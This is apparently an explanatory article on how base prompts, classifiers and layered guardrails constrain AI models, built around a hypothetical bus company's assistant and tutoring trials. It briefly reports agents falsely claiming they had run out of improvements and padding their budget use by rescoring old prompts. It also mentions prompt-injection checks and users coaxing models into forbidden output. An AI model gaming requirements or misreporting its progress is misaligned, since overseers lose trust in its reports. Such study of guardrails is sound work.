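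GPT-4o's 92% comes from another test by Mu and colleagues, in which the base prompt set the rules of a security task or a children's game. In one case, the model had to keep a key secret from everyone except one named person. Such a rule makes little sense if any user can cancel it, which may be why GPT-4o followed it much more reliably than a rule about length.

If so, passengers would find it easier to get Northmoor's assistant to break line 5, the 80-word limit, than line 6, the ban on improper refund promises. Usama and Chang's internal measurements might have suggested the reverse, but they came from different models and prompts.

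### Adding more rules

Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 guardrails in the real base prompts they collected. To test larger numbers, they adapted the prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if the player does this, write that". They triggered each rule once, in random order, and counted a run as a success only if the model obeyed every rule. No message conflicted with the prompt or tried to trick the model. Over 100 runs for each number of rules, all five models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their success rates fell close to zero as the number approached 20.

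All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this decline. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, succeeds in 59% of runs with five rules (0.9⁵) and 12% with 20 (0.9²⁰). Even a 5% success rate with 20 rules would be consistent with following each rule 86% of the time. Each added rule also needs a message to trigger it, which lengthens the conversation, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more rules from that of a longer conversation. Mu and colleagues suggest that too many guardrails overwhelm a model's "working memory". That may be true, but showing it would require the success rate for each rule.

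The all-or-nothing figure can still be the relevant one for a developer. If an answer quotes the right fare in the right format but promises an improper refund, obeying two rules out of three does little to help Northmoor. However, most passengers' questions involve only a few of the seven lines, so a rule that rarely applies reduces full compliance less than these curves suggest.

### Long conversations

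Every request includes the base prompt, but its share of the input shrinks as a conversation grows. Excluding company documents, Northmoor's seven-line base prompt makes up 80% of the first request and 11% of the tenth. Qin and colleagues found that the share of attention three open-weight models gave to the base prompt also fell from turn to turn.

Their results on obedience are easy to misread. They report the percentage of conversations in which every answer so far has been right, and that figure can only go down. Dividing each percentage by the one before gives the success rate at that turn among conversations with no earlier mistake. For the 356 conversations in which later messages depended on earlier ones, the results are:

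| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: no mistake so far | 84.8% | 68.5% | 53.1% | 43.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o: success at this turn | 84.8% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-72B: no mistake so far | 78.9% | 54.8% | 37.9% | 23.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2-72B: success at this turn | 78.9% | 69.5% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 53.2% |

After the first turn, GPT-4o shows no steady decline. Qwen2-72B does get worse, even though the conversations that reach the fifth turn are presumably the easier ones. Later messages may also have been harder, since they drew on more of the conversation. Five turns is short, so Mu and colleagues' longer tests are useful here. They placed up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before the final request. When the examples were spread over separate turns, their best version of Llama 3.1 8B strayed from its base prompt more often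 as the number of examples grew.

A model's mistakes also seem to make later mistakes more likely. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, its later answers improved, mostly in conversations where each message built on the last. Northmoor's software already resends the whole history with each request, so if an answer runs to 200 words, the software could replace it with a shortened version before the next request. The history would then not include an example of the model ignoring the instruction to be brief.

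### Results on newer models

All of these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. In the tests by Mu and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini stayed on task in 82% of the cases with unrelated examples, against 55% for GPT-4o. In a game where players try to persuade the model to reveal an access code, both scored about 85%. Reasoning seems to help a model find the rule that applies, but to help less when the user argues against that rule.

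A developer might hope to get the same benefit by sending each draft back to the model with a request to check it against the base prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score on the handwritten cases from 47% to 52% but lowered the score on the security tasks and games from 55% to 51%. Another method worked better. Classifier-free guidance computes each token's probability with and without the base prompt and exaggerates the difference:

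new score = log p(without) + γ × (log p(with) − log p(without))

With γ at 1, guidance changes nothing. If the model is choosing between "no" and "yes", and the base prompt raises "no" from 30% to 60%, setting γ to 2 raises it to 84%. Guidance raised Llama's score on the handwritten cases from 47% to 58%. Northmoor normally can't use it, because only the provider of a closed model controls how the model picks its tokens.

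The best evidence on current closed models comes from a provider. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that cover the text-related parts of the Model Spec. In one, the developer sets up HaikuBot, which must always answer with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. Only a single haiku passes. The conflict is similar to those in *Control Illusion*, except that the base prompt states the developer's wishes unambiguously.

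| Model | Answers that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The failure rate fell from 28% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. With 596 conversations, the margin of error is about three points, so the improvement is real, but the differences among the later models may not be. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also ranked first, so the results call for some caution. The test also used a version of the Model Spec that OpenAI had revised since training the older models.

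These percentages cover honesty, style and safety as well as precedence, so they are not rates of obedience to a base prompt. Guo and Wolfe report that respect for the chain of command improved, but they advise against reading much into the absolute scores, which don't account for how common or important each situation is. Their conversations are everyday ones, and determined users can sometimes get past a base prompt that ordinary users never would. The published results for the adventure game and the formatting conflicts don't include any GPT-5 models. Newer models may do far better on both, but we can't tell how much better from the 2026 scores.

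OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and obedience may well have improved again. Even so, if 10,000 passengers a month ask Northmoor about refunds and the model obeys line 6 in 99% of its answers, 100 passengers will get a promise the company never meant to make.

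## What can guardrails outside the model add?

If Northmoor's model makes 100 improper refund promises in 10,000 answers, a separate check that catches 95% of them lets five through. If the check is a model, it will also block some correct answers, perhaps more than the faulty ones it blocks. A check written in ordinary code applies its rule exactly, but many of the rules a developer cares about are hard to write as code.

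### One message through seven steps

A passenger writes, "I bought a £4.50 day ticket last week and never used it. Can I have my money back?", and adds a payment card number.

1. The input filter removes the card number. Ordinary code can find any run of digits in the usual pattern, so the number never reaches the provider. Filters for abuse or for attempts to override the base prompt are usually models, and they let this polite message through.
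2. The topic check, a small model, puts the probability that the message is off-topic at 3%. Northmoor blocks messages from 50% upward, so this one continues.
3. Northmoor's software sends the closed model the base prompt, the company documents and the message. The model drafts an answer that confirms a refund of £4.50, and it requests the refund through a tool.
4. Format validation counts the words and looks for times that are not on the 24-hour clock. This is code.
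5. The claims check compares £4.50 with the fare table. The comparison is exact, but the software has to find the claim first. Code that searches for a pound sign will miss "four pounds fifty", and a model that extracts claims will sometimes misread one.
6. The payment rule looks up the ticket, finds that it is unused and less than 28 days old, and releases the money. This is code too.
7. If the payment rule had refused, the software would have withheld the draft and passed the conversation to a member of staff. A fixed rule can trigger this handover, and so can a model's low confidence in its own judgement.

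Code can guarantee only what it tests. Format validation ensures that an answer has at most 80 words, but the answer can still be wrong. The payment rule is reliable only if the ticket records it uses are accurate.

Model-based guardrails are useful where nobody can list the cases in advance. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* guide describes a model that compares an assistant's actions with the user's request. If a user asks to schedule a meeting with a colleague and the assistant also accesses the user's bank accounts, the check should flag the second action, even though no developer wrote a rule for that case.

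### From a written policy to a score

A classifier guardrail turns a policy into a number and then into a decision. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built one for off-topic messages before it had any real users to learn from. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe the steps:

1. They defined an off-topic message as one that is irrelevant to the scope set out in the application's base prompt, and listed difficult cases such as very short messages.
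2. GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs of a base prompt and a user message, half of them on-topic and half off-topic.
3. They trained small models on some of these pairs to output the probability that a message is off-topic.
4. Whoever runs the application sets a threshold, and the software blocks any message that scores above it. GovTech's teams typically choose a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

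The classifier receives the base prompt along with the message, so Northmoor could use it without retraining by supplying its own seven-line prompt. Suppose a passenger asks, "When is the last bus from the stadium, and who's playing tonight?", and the classifier returns an off-topic score of 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 would block the message, but 0.6 would let it through. Lowering the threshold catches more off-topic messages but also blocks more real questions about buses.

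Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are off-topic, and recall is the share of off-topic messages that the classifier flags. Chua and colleagues tested several methods on about 17,000 new pairs:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that reads both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| Trained classifier that reads them separately | 99% | 95% |
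| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic messages | 94% | 97% |
| Similarity between the two texts, no training | 97% | 42% |

Each trained classifier takes about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor (GPU), and GovTech has used the system internally since September 2024. But a model wrote the test messages, and real users may write differently. When the researchers paired harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with unrelated base prompts, the top-ranked classifier in the first table caught 83% of them and the second-ranked caught 99%. The first table is therefore not enough for a developer to choose a classifier.

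Another option is to restrict the model itself. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to confine two small open-weight models to questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They used a multiple-choice exam and counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a perfectly confined model would keep its STEM score and drop to zero elsewhere. The larger model, with 3 billion weights, scored as follows:

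| Method | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 51% | 67% | 59% |
| Prompt to reject other subjects | 48% | 52% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 66% | 57% |
| Model classifies the question first | 49% | 55% | 65% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 44% | 1% | 1% |

Only the probe, a classifier of the kind that Usama and Chang used, came close to confining the larger model. It also blocked some STEM questions, and in the smaller model it cut the STEM score from 38% to 20%. Delcourt and colleagues call fine-tuning more effective than prompting, which fits their results for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

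Northmoor can't use a probe on a closed model, but it may not need one. These models are very small by commercial standards, and in GovTech's test GPT-4o refused 97% of off-topic messages with instructions alone. A classifier that reads only text, like GovTech's, works in front of any closed model.

### Why most blocked messages can be legitimate

GovTech's test data were half off-topic. A bus company's messages mostly concern buses, and this changes what the scores mean.

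Suppose Northmoor receives 10,000 messages and 1% of them are out of scope. Its filter catches 95% of the out-of-scope messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Out of scope | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Two thirds of the blocked messages (198 of 293) came from passengers with a proper question. In general, if π is the share of messages that are out of scope, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then:

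precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same filter's precision is 32% if 1% of messages are out of scope, 71% if 5% are, and 98% if half are. GovTech's best classifier had 99% precision and recall on balanced data, so its false alarm rate must have been about 1%. On Northmoor's traffic, its precision would be roughly 50%.

When violations are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching the last few violations. Perfect recall would raise the precision of Northmoor's filter from 32% to 34%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. The same effect appears in tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested such tools and calculated that if 2% of references were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine.

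False alarms also distort a developer's statistics. Northmoor's filter flags 2.93% of messages, so a manager who read only the dashboard would think that out-of-scope messages were three times as common as they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a standard correction, which needs r and f from a sample that people have labelled:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f) = (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01

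According to the same paper, most false alarms in its field were borderline material, and few were harmless. Many of Northmoor's 198 false alarms might also be borderline, like the stadium question, which is partly about buses.

The filter stops 95 out-of-scope messages but wrongly blocks 198 others, so it is worth having only if answering an out-of-scope message is more than about twice as bad as turning away a passenger (198/95 ≈ 2.1). The case is weaker if the base prompt already stops most of these messages. If line 2 leads the model to decline 80 of the 100, and the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's, the filter stops only 19 more and the ratio rises to about 10. Answering a request for a sonnet costs Northmoor a fraction of a penny, so Northmoor would probably do better without this filter, or with a much higher threshold.

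The trade-off is different for refund promises, because a missed one may cost money while a false alarm only delays an answer. A check can also trigger a milder response than blocking. Northmoor could send the 293 flagged messages to staff, who would need just under ten hours to read them at two minutes each.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later guardrails. One of them, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, is a toolkit for arranging checks around a model. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes how developers use a special language, Colang, to write the paths a conversation may take, and attach checks to inputs and outputs. Northmoor could write a path that leads from any mention of an injury to the staff telephone number. Other models can help run the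 checks, so the toolkit could still miss a mention of an injury even if the path is written precisely.

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to sort messages and answers into set safety categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. It begins its output with the word "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) describes how to get a score from the probability that this first token is "unsafe". If the model's raw score for "unsafe" is 1.5 higher than for "safe", and other tokens have negligible probability, that probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁵), or 82%. A developer can then set a stricter or looser threshold than the model's choice of word implies.

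A model with fixed categories must be retrained before it can apply a new one. Improper refund promises are in no standard list of harms, so Llama Guard would let them all through. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the developer puts a written policy where the base prompt normally goes and the text to check where the user's message goes. The developer can then change the policy by editing it, without retraining the model. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then outputs a label, with a short explanation if the developer asks for one.

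OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts for such a policy. Northmoor's might look like this:

| Part | Northmoor's refund policy for the checking model |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Return 1 if the answer breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't. |
| Definitions | A promise is any statement that Northmoor will pay a refund. |
| Criteria | A promise is a violation unless the ticket record says "eligible". Quoting the refund terms is allowed. |
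| Examples | "Your money is on its way" with no eligible ticket: 1. "Unused tickets qualify for 28 days": 0. |

The guide advises against words like "generally" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle policies of around 10,000.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger safeguard model labelled 46% of texts correctly on an internal test, compared with 43% for GPT-5 Thinking and 33% for the model it derives from. A text counted only if the model was right under several policies at once, which is why these figures look low. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The safeguard model's main advantage is flexibility, which makes it a good candidate for Northmoor,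 which has one unusual rule and no labelled data.

A checking model that follows written instructions can also follow instructions in the text it checks. In OpenAI's chat tests, users tried to trick models into saying a phrase that the developer had forbidden. The larger safeguard model resisted 79% of the time, compared with 91% for the model it derives from. OpenAI doesn't intend the safeguard models for chat, but a passenger's message still reaches them. *GuardNet* (2026) avoids much of this weakness by using small networks that can't follow instructions and can output only a label.

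The cloud platforms offer both kinds of check. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails combines policies written in ordinary language with trained classifiers, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns severity scores for set categories and lets customers choose the thresholds. Databricks lets customers add their own models or pattern-matching code. OpenAI's guardrails library has an off-topic check that needs only a written description of the business and a threshold. The example on OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* page uses a threshold of 0.7.

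### Measured errors and delays

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and dedicated guard models on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven public safety tests. Half of the items were harmful.

| General model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% |

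The six open-weight general models flagged 33% of harmless items on average, and all four dedicated guard models flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it was never meant to catch many of the items it missed. Some of the harmless items were deliberately misleading, so ordinary questions about bus fares should cause far fewer false alarms than these figures suggest.

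In legal tests built on a US state bar's rules, *Poly-Guard* (2025) recorded no false alarms for Azure's tool and about 6% for Bedrock's. False alarm rates are of little use to a developer without the matching miss rates, because a tool that never flags anything would also have no false alarms.

Hu also tested whether models' confidence scores are useful. All six open-weight general models were overconfident. Developers can reduce this overconfidence by dividing the logarithm of the odds by a constant, called a temperature, which they fit on labelled examples. For example, log-odds of 4 correspond to 98% confidence, which a temperature of 2.7 lowers to 81%. The adjustment brings confidence closer to actual accuracy without changing which answer is rated most likely or which cases have the lowest confidence.

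That ordering determines how much human review can help. When Hu sent the least confident half of the items to a reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma 2 9B. For OLMo 2 it was still 25%, because many of its mistakes were confident ones. Few companies could afford to have people read half their messages, so the practical gain would be smaller.

Checks also take time, and published figures vary widely:

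| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Off-topic classifier of Chua and colleagues, on a GPU | 0.03 s |
| *GuardNet*, on an ordinary processor | 0.05 s |
| OpenAI's action check with GPT-4.1 mini | 1.5 s (median) |
| The same check with GPT-5 | 4.0 s (median) |

These figures come from different tasks and hardware, so they show only the rough scale. Slower checks are often more accurate. Two general models of 7 and 8 billion weights scored higher than *GuardNet* at spotting attacks, but took some 20 seconds on the same processor, about 400 times as long. In OpenAI's test of the action check, GPT-5 caught 99.8% of misaligned actions at a false alarm rate of 1%, and GPT-4.1 mini caught 98.6%. For most developers, that difference wouldn't justify the extra 2.5 seconds GPT-5 takes.

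Part of the delay in reasoning models comes from writing the reasoning out. *RealGuard* (2026) trained guard models to reason through internal calculations instead. They used 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens than comparable models that write out their reasoning, and were slightly more accurate. Another way to reduce the delay is to run a fast check first. OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to select the content that its slower model examines, and in some cases lets the slower model finish after the user has received an answer. Northmoor could accept a late check on tone, but it would want the refund check to finish before the user receives the answer.

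NVIDIA reports that its first guardrail layer raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83% and added about half a second of delay, and that further layers brought detection close to 99% with little extra delay. More layers also produce more false alarms. Three independent filters that each wrongly flag 2% of legitimate messages will together flag 5.9% of them (1 − 0.98³).

### The course of a conversation

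Most of these checks cover one message or one answer at a time. A passenger with an expired ticket might argue with the assistant for ten minutes. The assistant calls the case "very understandable" in one answer, mentions in a later one that staff "often find a way", and suggests in another that the passenger keep their bank details to hand. No single answer includes a promise of a refund, but the passenger could reasonably expect one by the end.

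Ramnauth and colleagues designed the Grounded Observer framework for problems that build up this way. One model proposes an answer. A separate observer computes features of the answer and of the conversation so far, such as length, tone or the user's frustration, and compares them with rules called overlays. Each overlay has a rigidity, which sets how far an answer may stray from the rule.

In one example, an answer to a frustrated user must have an empathy score of at least 0.50. A draft that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03. If the overlay allows a gap of 0.05, the draft goes out, perhaps with advice to the model for its next answer. If the overlay allows only 0.01, the model has to write a new draft. After a set number of failed attempts, the software can send a fixed reply instead.

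In symbols, where s is the conversation so far:

p(answer sent | s) ∝ p(answer | s) × (1 if the observer accepts the answer, otherwise 0)

In the earlier toy calculation, Northmoor's model promised an improper refund 3.9% of the time. An observer that recognised and rejected nine in ten of these promises, and rejected nothing else, would cut this to about 0.4%. The observer needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models.

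Ramnauth and colleagues have used the framework in three settings, the first of which was small talk. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) told GPT-3.5 and two other models of the time to be a friendly companion who makes casual conversation. Across 150 conversations, the models' answers grew wordier, by about 0.1 points per response on a five-point scale, as well as more specific and less coherent. The researchers then added an observer to GPT-3.5 for another 50 conversations. It attached advice to 42% of the answers and forced a rewrite of 6%, and the answers became shorter and more coherent. After watching videos of a robot with and without the observer, 100 people rated the version with it 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales.

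The first of these results is partly circular, because the raters scored the same qualities that the observer enforced. The video ratings are better evidence, although the videos showed only five participants.

In the second setting, a robot helped autistic adults practise small talk at home. The system also had to decide whether to speak at all, and it skipped the session if its camera detected several people and its microphone picked up a conversation. In the third setting, a robot spent a month in a school's calming room for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. Each activity, such as breathing exercises or drawing, had its own observer, and a higher-level observer decided when to switch activities or stop. It sometimes had the robot interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, which an ordinary politeness rule would have forbidden.

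Ramnauth and colleagues say that these cases illustrate the design but don't prove that it beats other methods. They also point out that an observer can enforce only what its features measure, and may fail silently if a feature measures the user inaccurately. Northmoor can easily measure word counts, but to catch hints at refunds it would need another classifier, with its own threshold and false alarms.

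## When does narrowing a model improve its work?

Limiting a model to one task with a base prompt does not improve it the way practice improves a clerk who handles only refunds, because the prompt does not change the model's weights. When Delcourt and colleagues told a small model to reject questions outside science and mathematics, it did slightly worse on science and mathematics. If narrowing helps, it must be because of what the prompt adds to each request.

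### Three ways a base prompt can help

A base prompt can supply facts that the model lacks, as the fare table does for Northmoor's assistant. It can also specify details that a request leaves out. A passenger who asks "When is the last bus?" doesn't name a company and might want one time or a whole timetable. Line 1 specifies the company, and line 5 specifies the clock and the length of the answer, but the passenger still has to name the stop.

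Finally, it can rule out behaviour that the developer doesn't want, such as writing sonnets (line 2) or promising improper refunds (line 6). This is narrowing in the strict sense, and on its own it adds no knowledge. Suppose that, without the refund policy, the model answers a refund question correctly 60% of the time, makes an improper promise 20% of the time and misstates the 28-day limit the other 20%. If line 6 removed every improper promise and the other answers kept their proportions, then:

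p(correct | no promise) = p(correct) / (1 − p(promise)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%

The share of answers with the wrong limit would also rise, from 20% to 25%, and only the refund policy can lower it.

### Personas

Many developers write a persona, a sentence that gives the model a role, in the hope of better answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. They used open-weight models from four families and compared each role with no role. None of the roles raised accuracy significantly, and a few lowered it. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than others.

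Picking the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy considerably, but picking the best of several random guesses in hindsight would raise accuracy too. Someone who guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). When Zheng and colleagues tried to pick the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing a role at random.

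A possible reason lies in the three ways a prompt can help. "You are a lawyer" gives the model no legal information, and a multiple-choice question leaves little for a role to clarify. Persona prompts altered about half the layers in the models that Usama and Chang examined, but such changes don't necessarily make answers more accurate.

Roles do change the answers, though. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models, results varied more between personas than between rewordings. According to *Principled Personas* (2025), expert roles often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally made performance worse. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

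Whether a role helps also depends on the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every version of an expert role lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, though the shortest version lowered it least. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored out of ten, long expert roles raised the score for extracting information from a text by 0.65 points and lowered the coding score by the same amount. MT-Bench has only ten tasks in each category, so these differences are rough.

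Northmoor's assistant mostly extracts answers from company documents, so giving it a role might help slightly. Line 1 is useful mainly because it names the company. Changing it to "You are a world-class expert on bus fares" probably wouldn't help.

### Telling an agent what is possible

A single sentence can still have a large effect if it contains something the model doesn't know. In a case study from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) and wrote a prompt for a smaller model, which then produced poems. A judge model scored the poems by hidden criteria, which the agent had to learn. The agent could request a limited number of scores and revise its prompt along the way.

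The researchers added general advice to the agent's instructions. They recommended trying very different ideas and running controlled comparisons. They also told the agent that scores of around 9 were achievable, so a score of 4 was far from the best. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, this information about achievable scores alone raised the final result from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale. The advice didn't lead Opus to request more scores, but Opus wrote more between requests and learned more from each score.

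Changes to the scaffold, the software that runs the agent, also helped. In the most successful one, whenever an agent submitted a final answer, a fresh agent took over with a summary and all the earlier files. Together with the advice, this roughly doubled results at every budget.

Pushing agents to do more work went badly. When the software told them to keep working after each submission, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent insisting that it had run out of improvements, with more than half its budget left on average. When agents learned that they had to use 95% of the budget before the final test, they used it up by rescoring old prompts in large batches. A long instruction to "really try" had no positive effect either.

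None of this narrowed the model. The most useful sentence gave a fact that the researchers could state because they knew the task was learnable. A developer with a new problem often won't know what score is achievable, and might set an agent an impossible target. The tests also covered only one kind of task, with five judges, so the doubling may not carry over to other work.

### A tutor that withholds answers

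Ruling out one behaviour made a clear difference in a field experiment at a large Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the experiment with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 in autumn 2023. They reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

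Each class took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. A teacher first reviewed a topic. The students then solved practice problems, and finally they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both parts counted toward students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

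- The control classes had only their notes and textbook.
- The second group also had a plain chat assistant built on GPT-4. Its base prompt contained the problem and told the model to tutor the student and to follow the student's instructions carefully.
- The third group had a tutor built on the same model, with a much longer prompt. The model had to ask for the student's own work first, give as small a hint as possible and never reveal the full solution. It also had to refuse to discuss anything except the problem.

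Teachers supplied the rest of the tutor's prompt. For each problem they wrote a correct solution, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the steps to reach it, and a note that a student might think the slope is 2 instead of 2/3.

Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages gives these scores out of 100:

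| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain assistant | 42.1 (+48%) | 26.7 (−17%) |
| Tutor | 64.5 (+127%) | 31.7 (no significant change) |

The plain assistant improved practice scores but harmed learning. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and prevented most of the harm, but its students did no better on the exam than those who had no AI. The margin of error on the exam result runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two.

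Students using the plain assistant most often just asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues did the same ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and the assistant was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable further effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying, since students who had studied the faulty solutions should have repeated the errors in the exam. Students with the tutor sent more messages and more often attempted a solution themselves.

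The experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell exactly how much the teachers' material contributed. The solutions probably explain much of the gap in practice scores, because they let GPT-4 check work on problems it often got wrong alone. The ban on giving answers probably did more to protect exam scores, since the plain assistant's mistakes don't seem to have caused the harm. A fourth group, given hints but no teachers' solutions, would have tested this. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, which makes supplied solutions less useful and copying even easier.

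Students misjudged the effects. Those with the plain assistant didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the harm.

### Later tutoring trials

Unrestricted access doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT and others had no AI. The students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and they were still 3.9 points ahead a week later.

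Only 9% of those who used AI mainly had it do the work for them, while 61% used it mainly for help and 27% did both. The gains faded for the 9%, but these students chose how to use the tool, so they may also have differed from the others in motivation. Still, with so few students relying mainly on AI to do their work, a tutor that withheld answers might have been less useful here than in Turkey, where most conversations with the plain assistant included a request for the answer or a bare restatement of the problem.

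Restrictions can also block good uses. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, divided 334 university students into three groups: one had only a textbook, one could use an AI tutor only after a period of independent reading, and one could use the tutor throughout. Students with unrestricted access did significantly better on the test than those who had to read first.

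The closest comparison of short and long prompts on the same models comes from Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*. Students took a mathematics test modelled on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate schools, then spent an hour with an AI tutor and took a second test. The table shows the average gain in percentage points:

| Tutor | Minimal prompts | Expanded prompts |
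|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 14.7 | 19.2 |

Minimal prompts did better in the first three rows, which are from a pilot, and expanded prompts did better in the last two. None of the differences was significant after adjustment, some of the pilot groups had only nine or ten sessions, and the last two rows compare students from different periods, so the results don't establish that newer models make better use of long instructions. In the main study, which used minimal prompts, an hour of AI tutoring raised mathematics and verbal scores by about six points more than no tutoring did, equivalent to the effect of expert human tutors. General models could apparently already teach for this exam, so a longer prompt had little to add.

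Teachers' knowledge of their own courses may be more valuable. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients to interview. In a trial with 7,200 students, scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The comparison classes received their tools a term later, so the trial measured the combined effect of everything the instructors added and can't isolate the effect of the prompts. The model also didn't always follow its instructions. One instructor changed a prompt several times and still found the model answering the discussion questions.

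Software can enforce a requirement that a prompt can't guarantee. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee who used a practice platform with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. For some pupils, the software also required three correct answers in a row before they could move on, so a pupil who got an answer from the tutor still had to solve the next problem. Among these pupils, the AI tutor raised scores a week later by about three points on the first type of exercise they had practised, though this result is only marginally significant. The rule without the tutor produced no clear gain.

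A short test may miss such effects. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) studied a small group of graduate students learning to program, and compared a tutor that questioned them with one that helped them improve their prompts. The differences emerged over time, not during the guided sessions.

### Instructions for negotiators

Choosing a better model can matter more than the instructions it receives. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy, acceptable prices and negotiating style, and the answers went into a base prompt for that person's agent. The agents then bargained without human help. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

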